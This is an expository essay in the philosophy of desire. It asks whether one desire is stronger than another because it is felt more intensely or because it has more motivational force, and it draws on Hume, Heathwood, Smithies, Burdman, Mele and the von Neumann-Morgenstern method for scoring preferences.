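# Which desire is strongest: felt intensity, motivational force, and how to infer what someone wants

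## What it is for one desire to be stronger than another

People want many things at once, and they want some of them more than others. Philosophers use "strength" for how much someone wants something. People often talk about the strength of their desires, as when someone says that she wanted a job badly, or that she wanted the cake but wanted to stay healthy more. It is harder to say what makes one desire stronger than another, because the usual signs of a strong desire do not always occur together.

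Suppose someone has just got up and is making breakfast, longing for her bed the whole time. She also wants to get some things done today, and she is acting on this desire even though she feels almost nothing about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses a case much like this one to show that a desire can be active in someone's mind without controlling what she does. Her feelings suggest that she wants to be in bed more than she wants to get on with the day, but her behaviour suggests the opposite.

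In *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, Baker describes what he takes to be the most natural account of strength, on which one desire is stronger than another if it both motivates more strongly and feels more intense. That works well enough when the same desire does both. But it gives no answer when one desire motivates more strongly and the other feels more intense, as with the woman making breakfast. We still need to know which of the two, motivation or feeling, makes a desire stronger in such cases, if either does.

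### Felt intensity and motivational force

Felt intensity is how strongly a person experiences a desire. The person may feel it beforehand, as craving or longing, or at the outcome, as pleasure at getting the thing or distress at missing it. Baker mostly means feelings at the outcome, though he allows that excitement, fear and longing beforehand may also matter.

Motivational force is a desire's power to make the person try to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the force of two desires using a case in which the person believes she could satisfy each by a different action, but not both. All else being equal, the desire she is then disposed to act on has the greater force.

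Behaviour is evidence of a desire's motivational force but is not the same thing, because a disposition need not show itself. Someone who craves a mango may stay at home because she has none and the shop is too far, though she would get one if it were easier. Baker says that when a goal is not directly within reach, a desire's pull on action also varies with how likely the person thinks her action is to bring the goal about, so a person who makes no effort to get a job may want it a great deal but think she has no hope. Burdman points out in *Dimensions of Desire Strength* that a desire with plenty of force can also lose to a rival that has more, and so never lead to action.

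Two further distinctions help to fix what is under discussion. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means. The same desire can be both: a father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Instrumental desires mostly borrow their strength. Suppose that a woman wants money for security and for her children's education. If she is rational, how much she wants the money depends on how strongly she wants each of those ends and on how much likelier the money makes them. Baker's version of this idea can be put roughly in symbols. Let *s*ᵢ be the strength of her intrinsic desire for end *i*, and let Δ*p*ᵢ be the amount by which having the money raises her chance of getting that end. Then

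strength of the desire for money ≈ Σᵢ *s*ᵢ × Δ*p*ᵢ

The formula is given in terms of the numbers *s*ᵢ, and the dispute is about what those numbers measure. This is why both Baker and Burdman concentrate on intrinsic desires.

The other distinction is between occurrent desires, which are active in the mind now, and standing desires, which persist while inactive. A student who wants to graduate still wants to when she is asleep. The longing for bed during breakfast is occurrent even though another desire outweighs it. An occurrent desire need not be conscious. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a person's desire for a new inkstand makes him clumsy enough to break his old one, though he has no thought or feeling of wanting a replacement. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real desires, and that a standing desire is just a disposition to have them. On either view, the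 sleeping student feels nothing about her degree and is doing nothing to get it, so anyone judging how strong her desire is, by either measure, has to consider what she would feel or try to do if it became active.

### Three jobs for desire strength

People use the notion of strength for several purposes, and it is easy to assume that one measure will serve them all.

The most familiar purpose is to explain and predict action. Burdman imagines someone asking why Martha drove three hours to meet Maia when she knew they would have only a short while together. The answer is that Martha wanted very badly to see her. Many philosophers have generalised from such explanations to a "law of desire", roughly the claim that people do what they most want to do. Motivational force is the obvious candidate for this purpose because it is by definition a tendency to produce attempts. Felt intensity can mislead,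 since an observer who knew only how the woman at breakfast felt would wrongly predict that she was about to go back to bed.

Strength also matters to someone who is still making up her mind. Baker describes standing in a record shop with a CD in his hand, wondering for several minutes whether he wants it. He wants it to some extent, or he would not be thinking about buying it. He is trying to find out whether he wants it more than he wants to keep his fifteen dollars. People ask the same question about careers and about having children, and it differs from asking what they ought to do. If several worthwhile careers are open to a person and none is required of her, it seems reasonable for her to pick the one she most wants. Desire has a larger role in Humean theories of reasons, on which a person's reasons for acting come from her desires. It is natural to add that stronger desires provide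 weightier reasons. On either view, the strength of a desire helps justify a choice as well as cause it.

One might object that expecting to enjoy a record, rather than wanting it, gives someone a reason to buy it. Baker finds this plausible, but he replies that we can't properly compare "do what you want" with "do what you would enjoy" until we know what wanting is.

The force of a desire at the moment of choice fits the deliberator's question rather badly. If an advertisement in the shop makes Baker more motivated to buy a CD, but he will be more motivated to return it once he is away from the advertisement, his motivation in the shop correctly predicts the purchase. Yet Baker thinks the later change of heart counts against his strongly wanting the CD, in the sense he was asking about. He also denies that a judgement about what one most wants is a forecast, since a person can judge that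 she most wants to keep her money and still expect to give in. A defender of motivational force could answer by looking at the person's dispositions across many situations and times instead of at a single moment. I think that is reasonable, but the averaged figure may no longer predict whether the person buys the CD.

Third, the strength of desires is used to weigh what is good for a person. According to the desire-fulfilment theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Heathwood reports in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all of the theory's defenders think satisfying a stronger desire brings a greater benefit. They therefore need some measure of strength, and motivational force is a problematic one for this purpose.

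Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, describes a smoker who resolves to quit. For a month he has intense cravings almost constantly, but he resists them because he wants even more not to smoke. If what he most wanted is what he was most motivated to do, he got what he most wanted at every moment of that month, yet the month was bad for him. In a variation, he dies at the end of the month from an unrelated brain aneurysm. No later gain in health makes up for the misery, so he would apparently have been better off smoking. In a smaller case, you crave the last slice of pizza but tell your friend that you couldn't eat another thing. You go on craving it all evening without wishing you had chosen differently. You did what you most wanted to do, but surely you did it for your friend's benefit rather than your own.

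Heathwood concludes that the word "desire" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed, for whatever reason, to try to get it. In the other sense, to want something is to find it genuinely attractive, and he holds that only this kind of desire matters for well-being. Genuine attraction is closer to felt intensity than to motivational force, though he does not claim to define it strictly.

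A desire theorist can avoid that conclusion by keeping motivational force as the measure and excluding some desires. Henry Sidgwick, for example, considered only what a person desires for himself and not benevolently for others, which deals with the pizza case. Heathwood replies that restricting the theory to desires about oneself excludes too much, since a fan's desire that her team win is not about herself, yet her life goes better when it wins. The smoker's desire not to smoke might be excluded as merely instrumental, a solution that once tempted Heathwood. Compulsions are harder to exclude in these ways. Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. He argued that this state gave him no reason to turn on radios, and Heathwood adds that doing so would not benefit him either. Such a desire can be intrinsic, and it has nothing to do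 with helping anyone else. Increasing its motivational force does not seem to make satisfying it any better for him.

A measure that correctly predicts what someone will do can therefore be the wrong one for working out what would benefit her. Felt intensity could be a poor predictor of action and still be a good guide to benefit. Likewise, the smoker's case is no reason to doubt that motivational force explains why he kept away from cigarettes.

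### Hume on calm and violent passions

David Hume distinguished a desire's felt intensity from its motivational force in Book 2 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He needed the distinction to answer an objection to his theory of motivation. He used "passions" broadly, for desires and aversions as well as emotions.

Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason and passion do not compete for control of a person's conduct. Through reasoning, he says, we discover how things are connected, such as that one causes another, but this discovery does not move someone who is indifferent to both. Reason alone therefore cannot produce an act of will. It also cannot hold back a passion, because only a contrary impulse can do that, and reason alone cannot produce one.

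People who restrain their anger or appetites often feel that reason is restraining them, which seems to conflict with Hume's view. He argues that a calm desire is restraining them and they mistake it for reason. Calm desires cause little emotion, and people know them more by their effects than by any feeling. Hume's examples are benevolence, resentment, love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. Reasoning also involves little feeling, so people confuse the two. The Hume scholar John P. Wright concludes that if there is anything like a combat in moral life, it is between calm passions and violent ones.

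For this explanation to work, a desire that someone barely feels must be able to outweigh one that she feels acutely. In *Of the causes of the violent passions*, Hume says that passions do not influence the will in proportion to their violence, by which he means the disorder they cause in a person's temper. "We must, therefore, distinguish betwixt a calm and a weak passion", he writes, and likewise between a violent passion and a strong one. He explains that a strong passion becomes calm once it is a settled principle of action, because habit and its own force have made everything else yield to it. With no opposition left, it stirs up little emotion, so it would rank low if we measured strength by feeling.

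The violence of a passion depends on more than how good its object is. The same good causes a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is remote. Obstacles and uncertainty agitate the mind, and this agitation strengthens whichever passion is dominant. Hume uses this to explain why forbidden things appeal to us.

Hume thought that a passion's violence and its force often rise together, though he denied that one is the measure of the other. He says that anyone who wants to push a man into doing something will usually do better to work on his violent passions than on his calm ones. Politicians with news to deliver, for example, first excite their listener's curiosity and then delay satisfying it, so that his impatience adds to the effect. Hume also writes that opposition gives a passion new "force and violence." Either the calm or the violent passions may prevail, depending on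 the person's character and present mood. He calls the prevalence of the calm passions over the violent "strength of mind," and adds that nobody has it all the time.

When Hume calls a passion strong, he means that it has power over the will. That suits his purpose of explaining action, but it does not settle what people are asking about when they deliberate. Strength in this sense is also no guide to what is good for a person, since Hume himself says that a trivial good can, in the right circumstances, produce a stronger desire than the most valuable enjoyment does, just as a well-placed one-pound weight can lift a hundred.

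### Theories of desire and their measures

Different theories of what a desire is also lead to different views of strength, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs each theory with a measure. On action-based theories, which it describes as the most widely held, a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring about the thing desired, which suggests measuring strength by motivational force. On pleasure-based theories, a desire is a disposition to be pleased when one seems to have the thing and displeased when one seems to lack it, so the measure is the amount of pleasure or displeasure. This covers part of felt intensity but leaves out the craving beforehand. On good-based theories, to desire something is to believe it good or for it to appear good, so a stronger desire is one whose object seems better. On an attention-based theory, strength is how insistently a person's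 thoughts turn to the considerations in favour of a thing, and on a learning-based theory, it is how much getting the thing would reinforce what she did to get it. On holistic theories, no single feature is the essence of desire, so strength might be some average of all these measures.

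## Felt intensity as the measure

Measuring a desire's strength by feeling is a minority position. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call the idea that desires are motivational states the main dogma about desire, and add that philosophers rarely defend it in detail. There are some good arguments for measuring by feeling, but "feeling" can mean several things. Suppose a woman has applied for a job and is waiting to hear. She may ache for it, and she may feel delighted when she pictures the offer arriving. When the letter comes, she will be thrilled or crushed. These feelings need not be equally intense, so there are at least three versions of the view.

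On the craving version, a desire is as strong as it feels to the person who is having it now.

On the anticipation version, a desire's strength depends on how pleasant it is to imagine having the thing, or how unpleasant it is to imagine going without it. Smithies defends this version in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. He holds that desiring something consists in feeling such pleasure or displeasure, or being disposed to feel it, and that the degree of pleasure corresponds to the strength of the desire. Imagining a thing can be pleasant even when wanting it is painful. His example is Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who takes pleasure in imagining that Demetrius loves her and suffers because he does not.

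On the outcome version, the strength of a desire is how pleased the person would be to learn that she was getting the thing, or how distressed to learn that she was not. Burdman credits this idea to Lloyd Humberstone's *Wanting, Getting, Having* (1990). It fits well with Galen Strawson's pleasure-based theory of desire in *Mental Reality* (1994). Smithies makes Strawson's theory more precise by tying the feeling to what the person believes, since someone whose wish comes true without her knowing it will not be pleased about it. The outcome version therefore concerns her reaction to the news, which may differ from how much she enjoys the thing. For example, she can be overjoyed to get a ticket for a match that then bores her.

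The anticipation and outcome versions count feelings a person would have in certain conditions, even if she feels nothing now. The craving version counts only what she actually feels, which makes it much easier to refute.

### The case for feeling

Hunger, thirst and sexual desire give the most obvious support for measuring a desire's strength by how intensely it is felt. Burdman rejects felt intensity as a complete account of strength, but he grants that people probably ordinarily have appetites in mind when they speak of desire, and that a sense of urgency is among the first things we associate with a strong desire. Feelings also come in degrees, as strength does.

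Feelings can also show someone that she wanted a thing more than she had admitted. In one of Burdman's examples, a person tells herself that she doesn't care much about a promotion. When she gets it, she feels great joy and realises how much she wanted it all along. The craving version does not help explain this, because she had noticed no craving. The outcome version explains it easily, because she was disposed the whole time to be overjoyed at the news.

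Smithies makes a related point about how people know what they want. You have to ask someone else, or watch what he does, to find out whether he wants another glass of wine, but you can tell whether you want one by thinking about having it and noticing whether the thought is pleasant. This is easy to explain if a desire consists in that sort of pleasure, but it is less clear why noticing a feeling should settle the question if a desire is a disposition to act.

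Someone who prefers motivational force as the measure can reply that feelings are evidence of a desire's strength but don't constitute it, much as a fever is evidence of an infection. Krista Lawlor, whom Smithies discusses, thinks that people routinely infer what they want from "internal promptings" of this kind. Smithies objects that we often know what we want without inferring it from anything. His objection seems right about the wine but less so about the promotion, where the person does appear to draw a conclusion from her joy.

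Strawson invented the "weather watchers" to show that a creature could have desires with no link to action. They are intelligent beings who live rooted to the ground and take a profound interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, but they lack the physiology for behaviour and are not disposed to behave in any way. It still seems that one of them could want sunshine more than it wants the wind to drop. Neither desire has any motivational force, so something else must make one stronger than the other.

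One might deny that the weather watchers have desires, because a feeling that plays no part in producing action is not a desire. Smithies answers that their feelings would still give them reasons. If they came to believe that prayer could bring sunshine, they would have a reason to pray, though nothing in them would move them to do it. Heathwood leaves open whether anyone could be attracted to a thing without being at all motivated to get it. If the weather watchers are possible, they show that feeling is enough to rank the desires of a creature that cannot act. People have both feelings and motives, and their desires are hard to rank when they feel most strongly about one thing but are most motivated to get another.

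David Lewis's "madman" comes closer to that difficulty. He feels pain as we do, but his pain has quite different causes and effects. In Smithies's version, the madman holds his hand over a flame, finds the pain as unpleasant as anyone would, and is motivated to keep his hand there. Surely he wants the pain to stop, although all his motivation goes the other way. This is good evidence that a feeling can determine what someone wants even against his motivation. It is weaker evidence about how strong a desire is, because the case depends on a fault that reverses the usual connection between displeasure and action. The woman who longs for her bed while making breakfast has no such fault. Each of her desires inclines her towards its object, and the one she barely feels inclines her more.

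### Genuine attraction and well-being

Heathwood's claim that a person benefits only from getting what genuinely attracts her supports measuring desire by feeling in a different way. One of his cases comes from Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, a man longs to go for a walk, but a note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on his company. He goes, with a sinking heart, and says afterwards that he didn't want to visit at all. A critic might answer that he was free to take his walk, so he must have wanted the visit more. Both remarks can be true if "want" has the two senses that Heathwood distinguishes.

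Each sense has its own measure of strength. In the behavioural sense, strength depends on hypothetical choices. Given five options, a person most wants the one she would choose, next most wants the one she would choose if the first were unavailable, and so on. This ranks her desires but may not measure how strong each one is. In the genuine-attraction sense, strength is how much a thing appeals to her or how enthusiastic she is about it. Heathwood insists that this feeling is part of how she relates to the thing, rather than something added to a behavioural desire.

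Derek Parfit imagined a case that seems to need this distinction. He injects someone with a drug, and from then on the person wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, and the person always has a supply. Parfit found it implausible that the injection makes this person's life better just because he now satisfies a strong desire every day. Heathwood can agree if the person is merely disposed to take the drug. But if the drug really appeals to him and has no bad effects, Heathwood thinks he does benefit, as he would from being introduced to a new food he came to love.

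In another of Heathwood's cases, taken from Fred Feldman, a woman called Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum. She overhears another visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and now she wants not to be eaten by one. By the test of hypothetical choice, this is one of her strongest desires all day, since she would pay more to satisfy it than almost any other. But satisfying it plainly does not make her day better. Heathwood's explanation is that she knows there is no danger and so feels nothing about it.

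This explanation works on the craving version of felt intensity but not on the outcome version. Lois feels no craving or dread, so her desire is weak on the craving version. But she would be terrified to learn that a dinosaur was about to eat her, so her desire is very strong on the outcome version. A theory of well-being that used the outcome version would imply that she benefits greatly from overhearing a remark. Heathwood's argument therefore favours the feelings a person actually has over those she would have if she received bad news. *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* defends a similar condition, that a desire bears on welfare if and only if, and because, something about its object attracts the person.

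Heathwood also considers whether he has excluded too much. He describes a perfectly cool being that plays chess with the aim of winning but does not mind in the least whether it wins or loses. He thinks that winning does nothing for such a being, which he compares to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. We may be inclined to say that things go better for it when it wins, but he suspects that anyone who says so is imagining Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things and even cries.

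Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, doubts that there are two kinds of desire. Someone may be enthusiastic about a goal, pursue it for a time without any enthusiasm, and then find it attractive again, yet seem to have had one desire throughout. Attraction and motivation also both come in degrees. Mariqueo-Russell takes these points to suggest that desire is one thing with a felt and a motivational component. Heathwood had already said that little depends on this, since he could restate his view with a single kind of desire that has two magnitudes, provided that either can be zero, and count only the felt magnitude towards well-being. That reply seems to work, since none of Heathwood's cases depends on how many desires the person has.

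Anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure or interest, raises a harder objection. Mariqueo-Russell points out that people with a mild form of it may feel little enthusiasm for what they pursue, yet it is hard to believe that getting it never benefits them. A defender of genuine attraction could borrow Smithies's view that depression can mask a disposition to feel pleasure without removing it, and count what a person would feel if she were well. But Lois also has a disposition to feel strongly, which her confidence masks. The defender would have to explain why the depressed person's disposition counts towards well-being and Lois's does not.

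Mariqueo-Russell also describes a parent who makes a great sacrifice to save her children from terrible harm and is enthusiastic about doing so. Her desire is one of genuine attraction, so Heathwood must say that satisfying it benefits her, but we would still call what she does a sacrifice. Mariqueo-Russell directs this objection at people who use the distinction to explain self-sacrifice in general, and grants that Heathwood does not. If the parent dies, Heathwood can point to the later satisfactions she loses. If she survives, his answer is presumably the one he gives about someone who would love to see her friend eat the last slice of pizza, that the generous act may well be best for her too, but this is harder to accept when the loss is grave.

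### Desires that people do not feel

By definition, nobody directly experiences an unconscious desire, so on the craving version it has no strength, if it exists at all. On the other versions it can have some. The man who wants a new inkstand without knowing it might well be pleased to receive one, or enjoy the idea if it occurred to him. Repressed desires are harder to account for, because repression could block pleasure both at the thought and at the news. Smithies can say that repression masks the disposition, as he says depression does. He admits that it is hard to explain how masking a disposition differs from removing it, but he regards this as a problem about dispositions in general. If he is right, anyone who measures strength by motivational force faces it too.

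Burdman, following Michael Smith, gives the more ordinary case of someone who crosses the street because the market is on the other side. We would mention her desire to cross in explaining why she does, and she may be quite aware of that desire, yet it may not feel like anything at all. Someone who accepts the craving version has to find at least a dim feeling there and conclude that the desire is weak.

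The case is a weaker objection to the anticipation version. Smithies discusses a similar example of Feldman's, in which Bob's car has broken down and he has to walk a long way in the hot sun to buy beer. Bob doesn't enjoy the thought of the walk for its own sake. He may still take pleasure in it as a means, and so be pleased to find a way around a parade that is blocking his route. If he takes no pleasure in it even as a means, Smithies thinks we can reasonably deny that he wants to walk. His desire for beer and his belief about how to get it are enough to explain why he sets off. We can say the same about crossing the street. Anyone measuring only intrinsic desires can also set such cases aside.

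An intrinsic desire that involves no feeling would be a more serious problem. Feldman imagines a follower of Kant who wants to do his duty for its own sake and says honestly that he gets no pleasure from doing it. Smithies replies that if the man takes no pleasure even in the thought of doing his duty, and no displeasure in the thought of violating it, we may deny that he wants to do it and say instead that he does it because he believes it is right. To say this, Smithies has to reject the Humean theory of motivation, on which every action results from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. Philosophers who keep that theory have to say that the man has a desire that governs much of his conduct but has no felt intensity.

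### Feelings that mislead

In other cases someone feels the weaker of her two desires more intensely. Burdman takes one such case from Alfred Mele. A psychiatrist is sexually attracted to a patient, but she thinks that acting on the attraction would be wrong and could hurt her career. We can easily imagine that her desires to do the right thing and have a successful career are stronger, but that the sexual desire feels more intense. If so, the craving version ranks them wrongly. The outcome version may still rank them correctly, because losing her licence might devastate her, while she might be only a little sad to hear that the patient had moved to another city.

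Anger is another example. Mariqueo-Russell notes that road rage can give a driver a fleeting but strongly felt desire to shout at other motorists. We hesitate to call this a strong desire, because it disappears as soon as the driver's attention shifts. The case doesn't support using motivational force instead, since anger seems to increase that too.

Burdman adapts an example from Timothy Schroeder and tells it about himself. He wants to see his daughter again more than almost anything. If he thought he might not, he would be agitated, desperate, and hardly able to think about anything else. But he knows the few simple steps that will bring him to her, so the desire stays in the background while he works on his paper. The difference in feeling comes from his beliefs, and he wants to see her just as much either way. On the craving version, however, the desire is weak while he is working and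 would become strong if he received bad news.

The outcome version does better here, because the father is disposed to be desperate the whole time. But he would get little pleasure from learning that he will see his daughter, since he already expects to. If we measured desire only by pleasure in good news, we would have to rank the things people take for granted below pleasant surprises. Burdman makes this objection, saying that expectations also affect the pleasure of getting what one wants. A better measure would be the gap between how the father would feel on learning that he will see her and how he would feel on learning that he won't, starting from the same expectation each time. A defender of the outcome version would still have to say which expectation to use.

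Expectation can also make a feeling more intense. Burdman cites an experiment by Juliano and Brandon (1998), in which smokers reported stronger cravings when the experimenters led them to expect a chance to smoke soon. He thinks this belief made the desire more salient without making it stronger. The result alone does not establish this, because someone who accepts the craving version can say that the smokers wanted a cigarette more when they expected to have one soon. The result also relies on self-reports, and Burdman himself warns that craving questionnaires often leave people to decide what a "strong" craving is. He adds that studies of addiction rarely find craving ratings near the top of the scale, although addictive desires are a standard example of very strong desires.

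Expecting to get what he wants calms the father, while expecting a cigarette stirs up the smokers. Hume's remarks about near goods and uncertainty would explain both, since the cigarette is near and the father is sure he will see his daughter. To infer a desire's strength from how it feels now, one would have to correct for both nearness and certainty, and the two corrections can go in opposite directions.

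Smithies has a counterexample to the outcome version as well, which is why he prefers the anticipation version. Charlotte has seen an unusual sport called bossaball and wants to watch it again. The idea appeals to her because she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance. She would lose interest if she learned either that she would see it again or that she never would. Neither piece of news would please or distress her, so on the outcome version she has no desire to watch bossaball. Yet she does want to watch it, and she can tell because she enjoys imagining it.

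Daydreams are a problem for the anticipation version. Smithies describes enjoying the fantasy of abandoning work and family to live alone in the woods. He accepts that someone with this fantasy has some desire to do it, but says a much stronger desire not to abandon them outweighs it. That is plausible, but the daydream might be more pleasant than any thought about staying at home. The thought of losing his family would presumably be very unpleasant, but a pleasant daydream would probably leave that out. The ranking of desires then depends on how fully and vividly someone imagines each alternative. Baker observes that feelings also vary with mood and attention.

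### Comparing different kinds of feeling

To rank two desires by feeling, we have to compare feelings that may be of different kinds. Baker says that satisfying a desire may bring happiness, relief, sensual pleasure or a cool sense of intellectual clarity, and that frustrating one may bring sadness, irritation, anger or despair. He discusses Krister Bykvist's (2009) remark that we have no idea what it would mean to be as proud of one thing as we are pleased about another. It is hard to make sense of someone being as proud of having run a marathon as she is pleased by the chance to watch television, or of loneliness that is just slightly stronger than the mild excitement of speeding on a highway. Considering only pleasures hardly helps, because solving a hard intellectual problem, having a cold drink on a hot day and listening to a Tom Waits song are all pleasant but feel very different.

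Some of these comparisons are easy. The pride of finishing a first marathon is clearly more intense than the pleasure of watching a mediocre sitcom. Baker concludes that we can compare different kinds of feeling when the difference in intensity is large, but that when they are close there is often no fact about which is more intense. It is hard to make sense of a pride that exactly equals a pleasure, whereas we know what it would be for two stones to weigh the same. So the fact that two stones can differ in weight without our detecting it doesn't show that two different kinds of feeling can differ in intensity in the same way. The problem affects all three versions, because imagined or expected feelings differ in kind as much as present ones do. It is least serious when the desires are alike, as when someone chooses between two things to eat.

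Even if we could compare feelings perfectly, they might not be enough to measure a desire's strength. Baker imagines two people who would be equally happy to find their offices clean, but only one of them is motivated to clean. He grants that the other may strongly desire a clean office, but he thinks it obvious that the one willing to clean wants it more. A defender of felt intensity could reply that they want it equally and one minds the effort less. If Baker is right, none of the three versions fully accounts for strength, since the two people could crave a clean office equally, enjoy the thought of it equally and be equally pleased to get it.

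## Motivational force as the measure

If Baker is right about the two office workers, how strongly someone wants a thing depends at least partly on how much the desire moves her to get it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers typically go further and say that a desire's strength just is its power over action. This view is appealing partly because wanting and trying are closely connected. Elizabeth Anscombe called trying to get a thing the primitive sign of wanting it. But people often want things they are not trying to get, so turning this sign into a measure takes some work.

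### From choice to causal power

What a person does depends on her beliefs as well as the strength of her desires. This is a problem for the simplest proposal, that her stronger desire is the one she acts on. Suppose a man would love to see an old friend but spends the evening at the cinema because he thinks she has moved abroad. He may well want to see her more than he wants to see the film.

People can also do things without wanting the result. A woman who stutters has a tendency to stutter, but she does not want to. Action-based theories therefore bring in what the person believes. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, discusses Robert Stalnaker's version, in which to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Someone who spoons salt into her coffee, thinking it is sugar, wants sweet coffee,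 because that is what she would get if she were right. Pineda-Oliva would count perceptions and memories along with beliefs, so that a dog can have desires too.

To compare two desires, we have to set aside everything else that affects the choice between them. The encyclopedia's test is therefore which desire a person is disposed to act on when all else is equal and she thinks she could satisfy each by a different action, but not both. The condition about different actions covers the man at the cinema, because we now ask what he would do if he knew that his friend was at home. We need the condition about not satisfying both because people often act on several desires at once. Mele (2013), in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, describes Ann, who is pedalling an exercise bike while reading an email and listening to the radio. Her behaviour does not show which of these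 she wants to do most.

"All else is equal" covers the effort and expense of each action and its chance of success. Like Baker, Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, holds that a person's motivation to do something increases both with the strength of her desire and with how likely she thinks the action is to satisfy it. Suppose for simplicity that motivation is the product of the two. A student has time for only one application. Her desire for a fellowship has strength 10, and she thinks she has a 20% chance of getting it. Her desire for a summer job has strength 4, and she thinks she has a 90% chance of getting it. Her motivation to apply is then 2 for the fellowship and 3.6 for the job, so she applies for the job even though she wants the fellowship more.

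This definition avoids one problem with craving. Burdman's desire to see his daughter hardly affects his feelings while he is working, but it may be as strong as ever, because he would still drop almost everything else to see her if he had to choose. A disposition can also exist while nothing triggers it, which is how Pineda-Oliva explains why people keep their desires while asleep.

We can know what someone is disposed to do without knowing what about her would make her do it. Burdman takes a fuller account from Alfred Mele's work of 1998 and 2003. Roughly, the strength of a desire is how much it, or the brain state underlying it, causally contributes to an attempt to satisfy it. Only an attempt is needed, since people can want something badly and fail to get it. Mele imagines a man struck by lightning and left permanently unable even to try to do anything. It still seems that one of his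 desires was stronger than another at that moment. This is awkward for the dispositional definition, because he may no longer be disposed to do anything. The causal account handles the case more easily, just as one engine can be more powerful than another when neither is attached to wheels.

Something can block a forceful desire, or a rival desire can outweigh it. Behaviour can also make a desire seem more forceful than it is. Someone who idly plays with her hair during a lecture is acting on a desire, but it may be a very weak one that nothing opposed.

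### The law of desire

If strength is motivational force, we would expect the strongest desire to prevail, as the law of desire claims. But the law is hard to state correctly. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith say that when people do something intentionally, they want to do it more than anything else they believe they can do at the time. Mele shows that this is false. Ann intentionally does three things at once, and she can't want to do each of them more than the other two. Joe most wants to dribble one basketball with his left hand while tossing another into the air with his right. He drops the second ball and is left dribbling the first. He is dribbling intentionally, but he wanted to do both more than he wanted to only dribble.

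In Chandra Sripada's version, a person who most wants to do something and thinks she is free to do it will do it if she does anything intentionally. Sripada recognises that a footballer who most wants to score from a penalty may kick the ball wide. Mele's own version is that when people act intentionally, they do, or at least try to do, what they are most motivated to do at the time. This avoids the problems because Joe and the footballer both try, and Ann is doing the combination of things that she most wants to do.

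The words "at the time" matter because motivation can change before someone acts. Mele describes a driver who wants to turn left more than he wants to do anything else. As he is about to turn, a dog runs into the road, and he doesn't turn. The law still holds, because by the time he would have turned, he no longer most wanted to.

Two desires may also be equally strong, as *Equal Desires and Self-Control* points out. In *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788, put into modern English by Jonathan Bennett in 2004), Thomas Reid describes a man who owes a shilling and has two hundred. He pays without difficulty, though he has no reason to prefer any one coin. To allow for ties, we can state the law this way: if a person does anything intentionally at a time, she does or tries to do something she wants to do at least as much as anything else she believes she can do then.

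This version of the law is about desires to do things, so it does not imply that people pursue the outcome they most want. The student wants the fellowship more than the summer job, but her desire to apply for the job is stronger because she is more likely to get it. Many philosophers doubt even this version, since people seem able to use self-control to resist their strongest desire.

### How much stronger: preferences between gambles

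So far we can only rank desires. We often want to know how much more someone wants one thing than another, and we can't learn that from a single choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that we can work it out from a person's preferences if she is minimally rational and her options include gambles.

Suppose a woman would most like a job in Lisbon (A), would next most like one in Leeds (B), and would least like to stay in her present job (C). Let A score 1 and C score 0. We offer her either Leeds for certain or a gamble that gives her Lisbon with probability *p* and her present job otherwise. She will take the gamble if *p* is nearly 1 and refuse it if *p* is nearly 0. At some point in between, she won't mind which she gets. If that point is 0.7, then

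score of B = (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.7

Moving from her present job to Leeds is therefore worth 0.7, and moving from Leeds to Lisbon is worth 0.3. She cares more than twice as much about getting from the worst option to the middle one as about getting from the middle one to the best.

The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. If we had used 0 and 100 instead, Leeds would score 70, and the steps would still be in the ratio of 7 to 3. But a score of 0 does not mean she has no desire to keep her present job. We also cannot compare her score with someone else's, because we fixed the ends of the scale separately for each person.

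The method requires her preferences to meet certain conditions, which real people's preferences sometimes violate. If she prefers one thing to a second and the second to a third, she must prefer the first to the third. Adding the same possibility, with the same probability, to both sides of a choice must not reverse her preference. There must also be some probability at which she is indifferent, and there would be none if she refused to risk C however small the chance.

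Even when they do, the scores may not measure exactly how strong her desires are. If the woman hates taking risks, she will insist on a better chance of Lisbon before she gives up a guaranteed job in Leeds. The score for Leeds will then be higher, though she likes Leeds no better. The scores also belong to whole outcomes, and a job in Lisbon might satisfy her desires for sunshine, money and adventure. To find the strength of any one of these desires, we would have to vary its object while keeping the others fixed. If we could do that, we could use the results as the *s*ᵢ in the formula for instrumental desires.

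### Is the law of desire trivial?

Reid thought that people who said the strongest motive always prevails had never explained what they meant by "strongest". Motives of the same kind are easy to rank, as a bribe of a thousand pounds is plainly a stronger motive than a bribe of a hundred, but it is harder to see how to compare money with fame, or duty with ambition. If we measure a motive's strength only by whether it prevails, the law is true by definition, and therefore trivial. Irving Thalberg revisited doubts about the notion of motivational strength in "Questions about Motivational Strength" (1985).

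*Dimensions of Desire* (2008), a blog post about a version of the law that its author once accepted, adds that defining a desire's strength by its success would make desires useless for prediction, because we couldn't tell what someone had wanted until she acted. It is also doubtful that her desires had any settled strength beforehand if small changes in her situation would have altered her decision.

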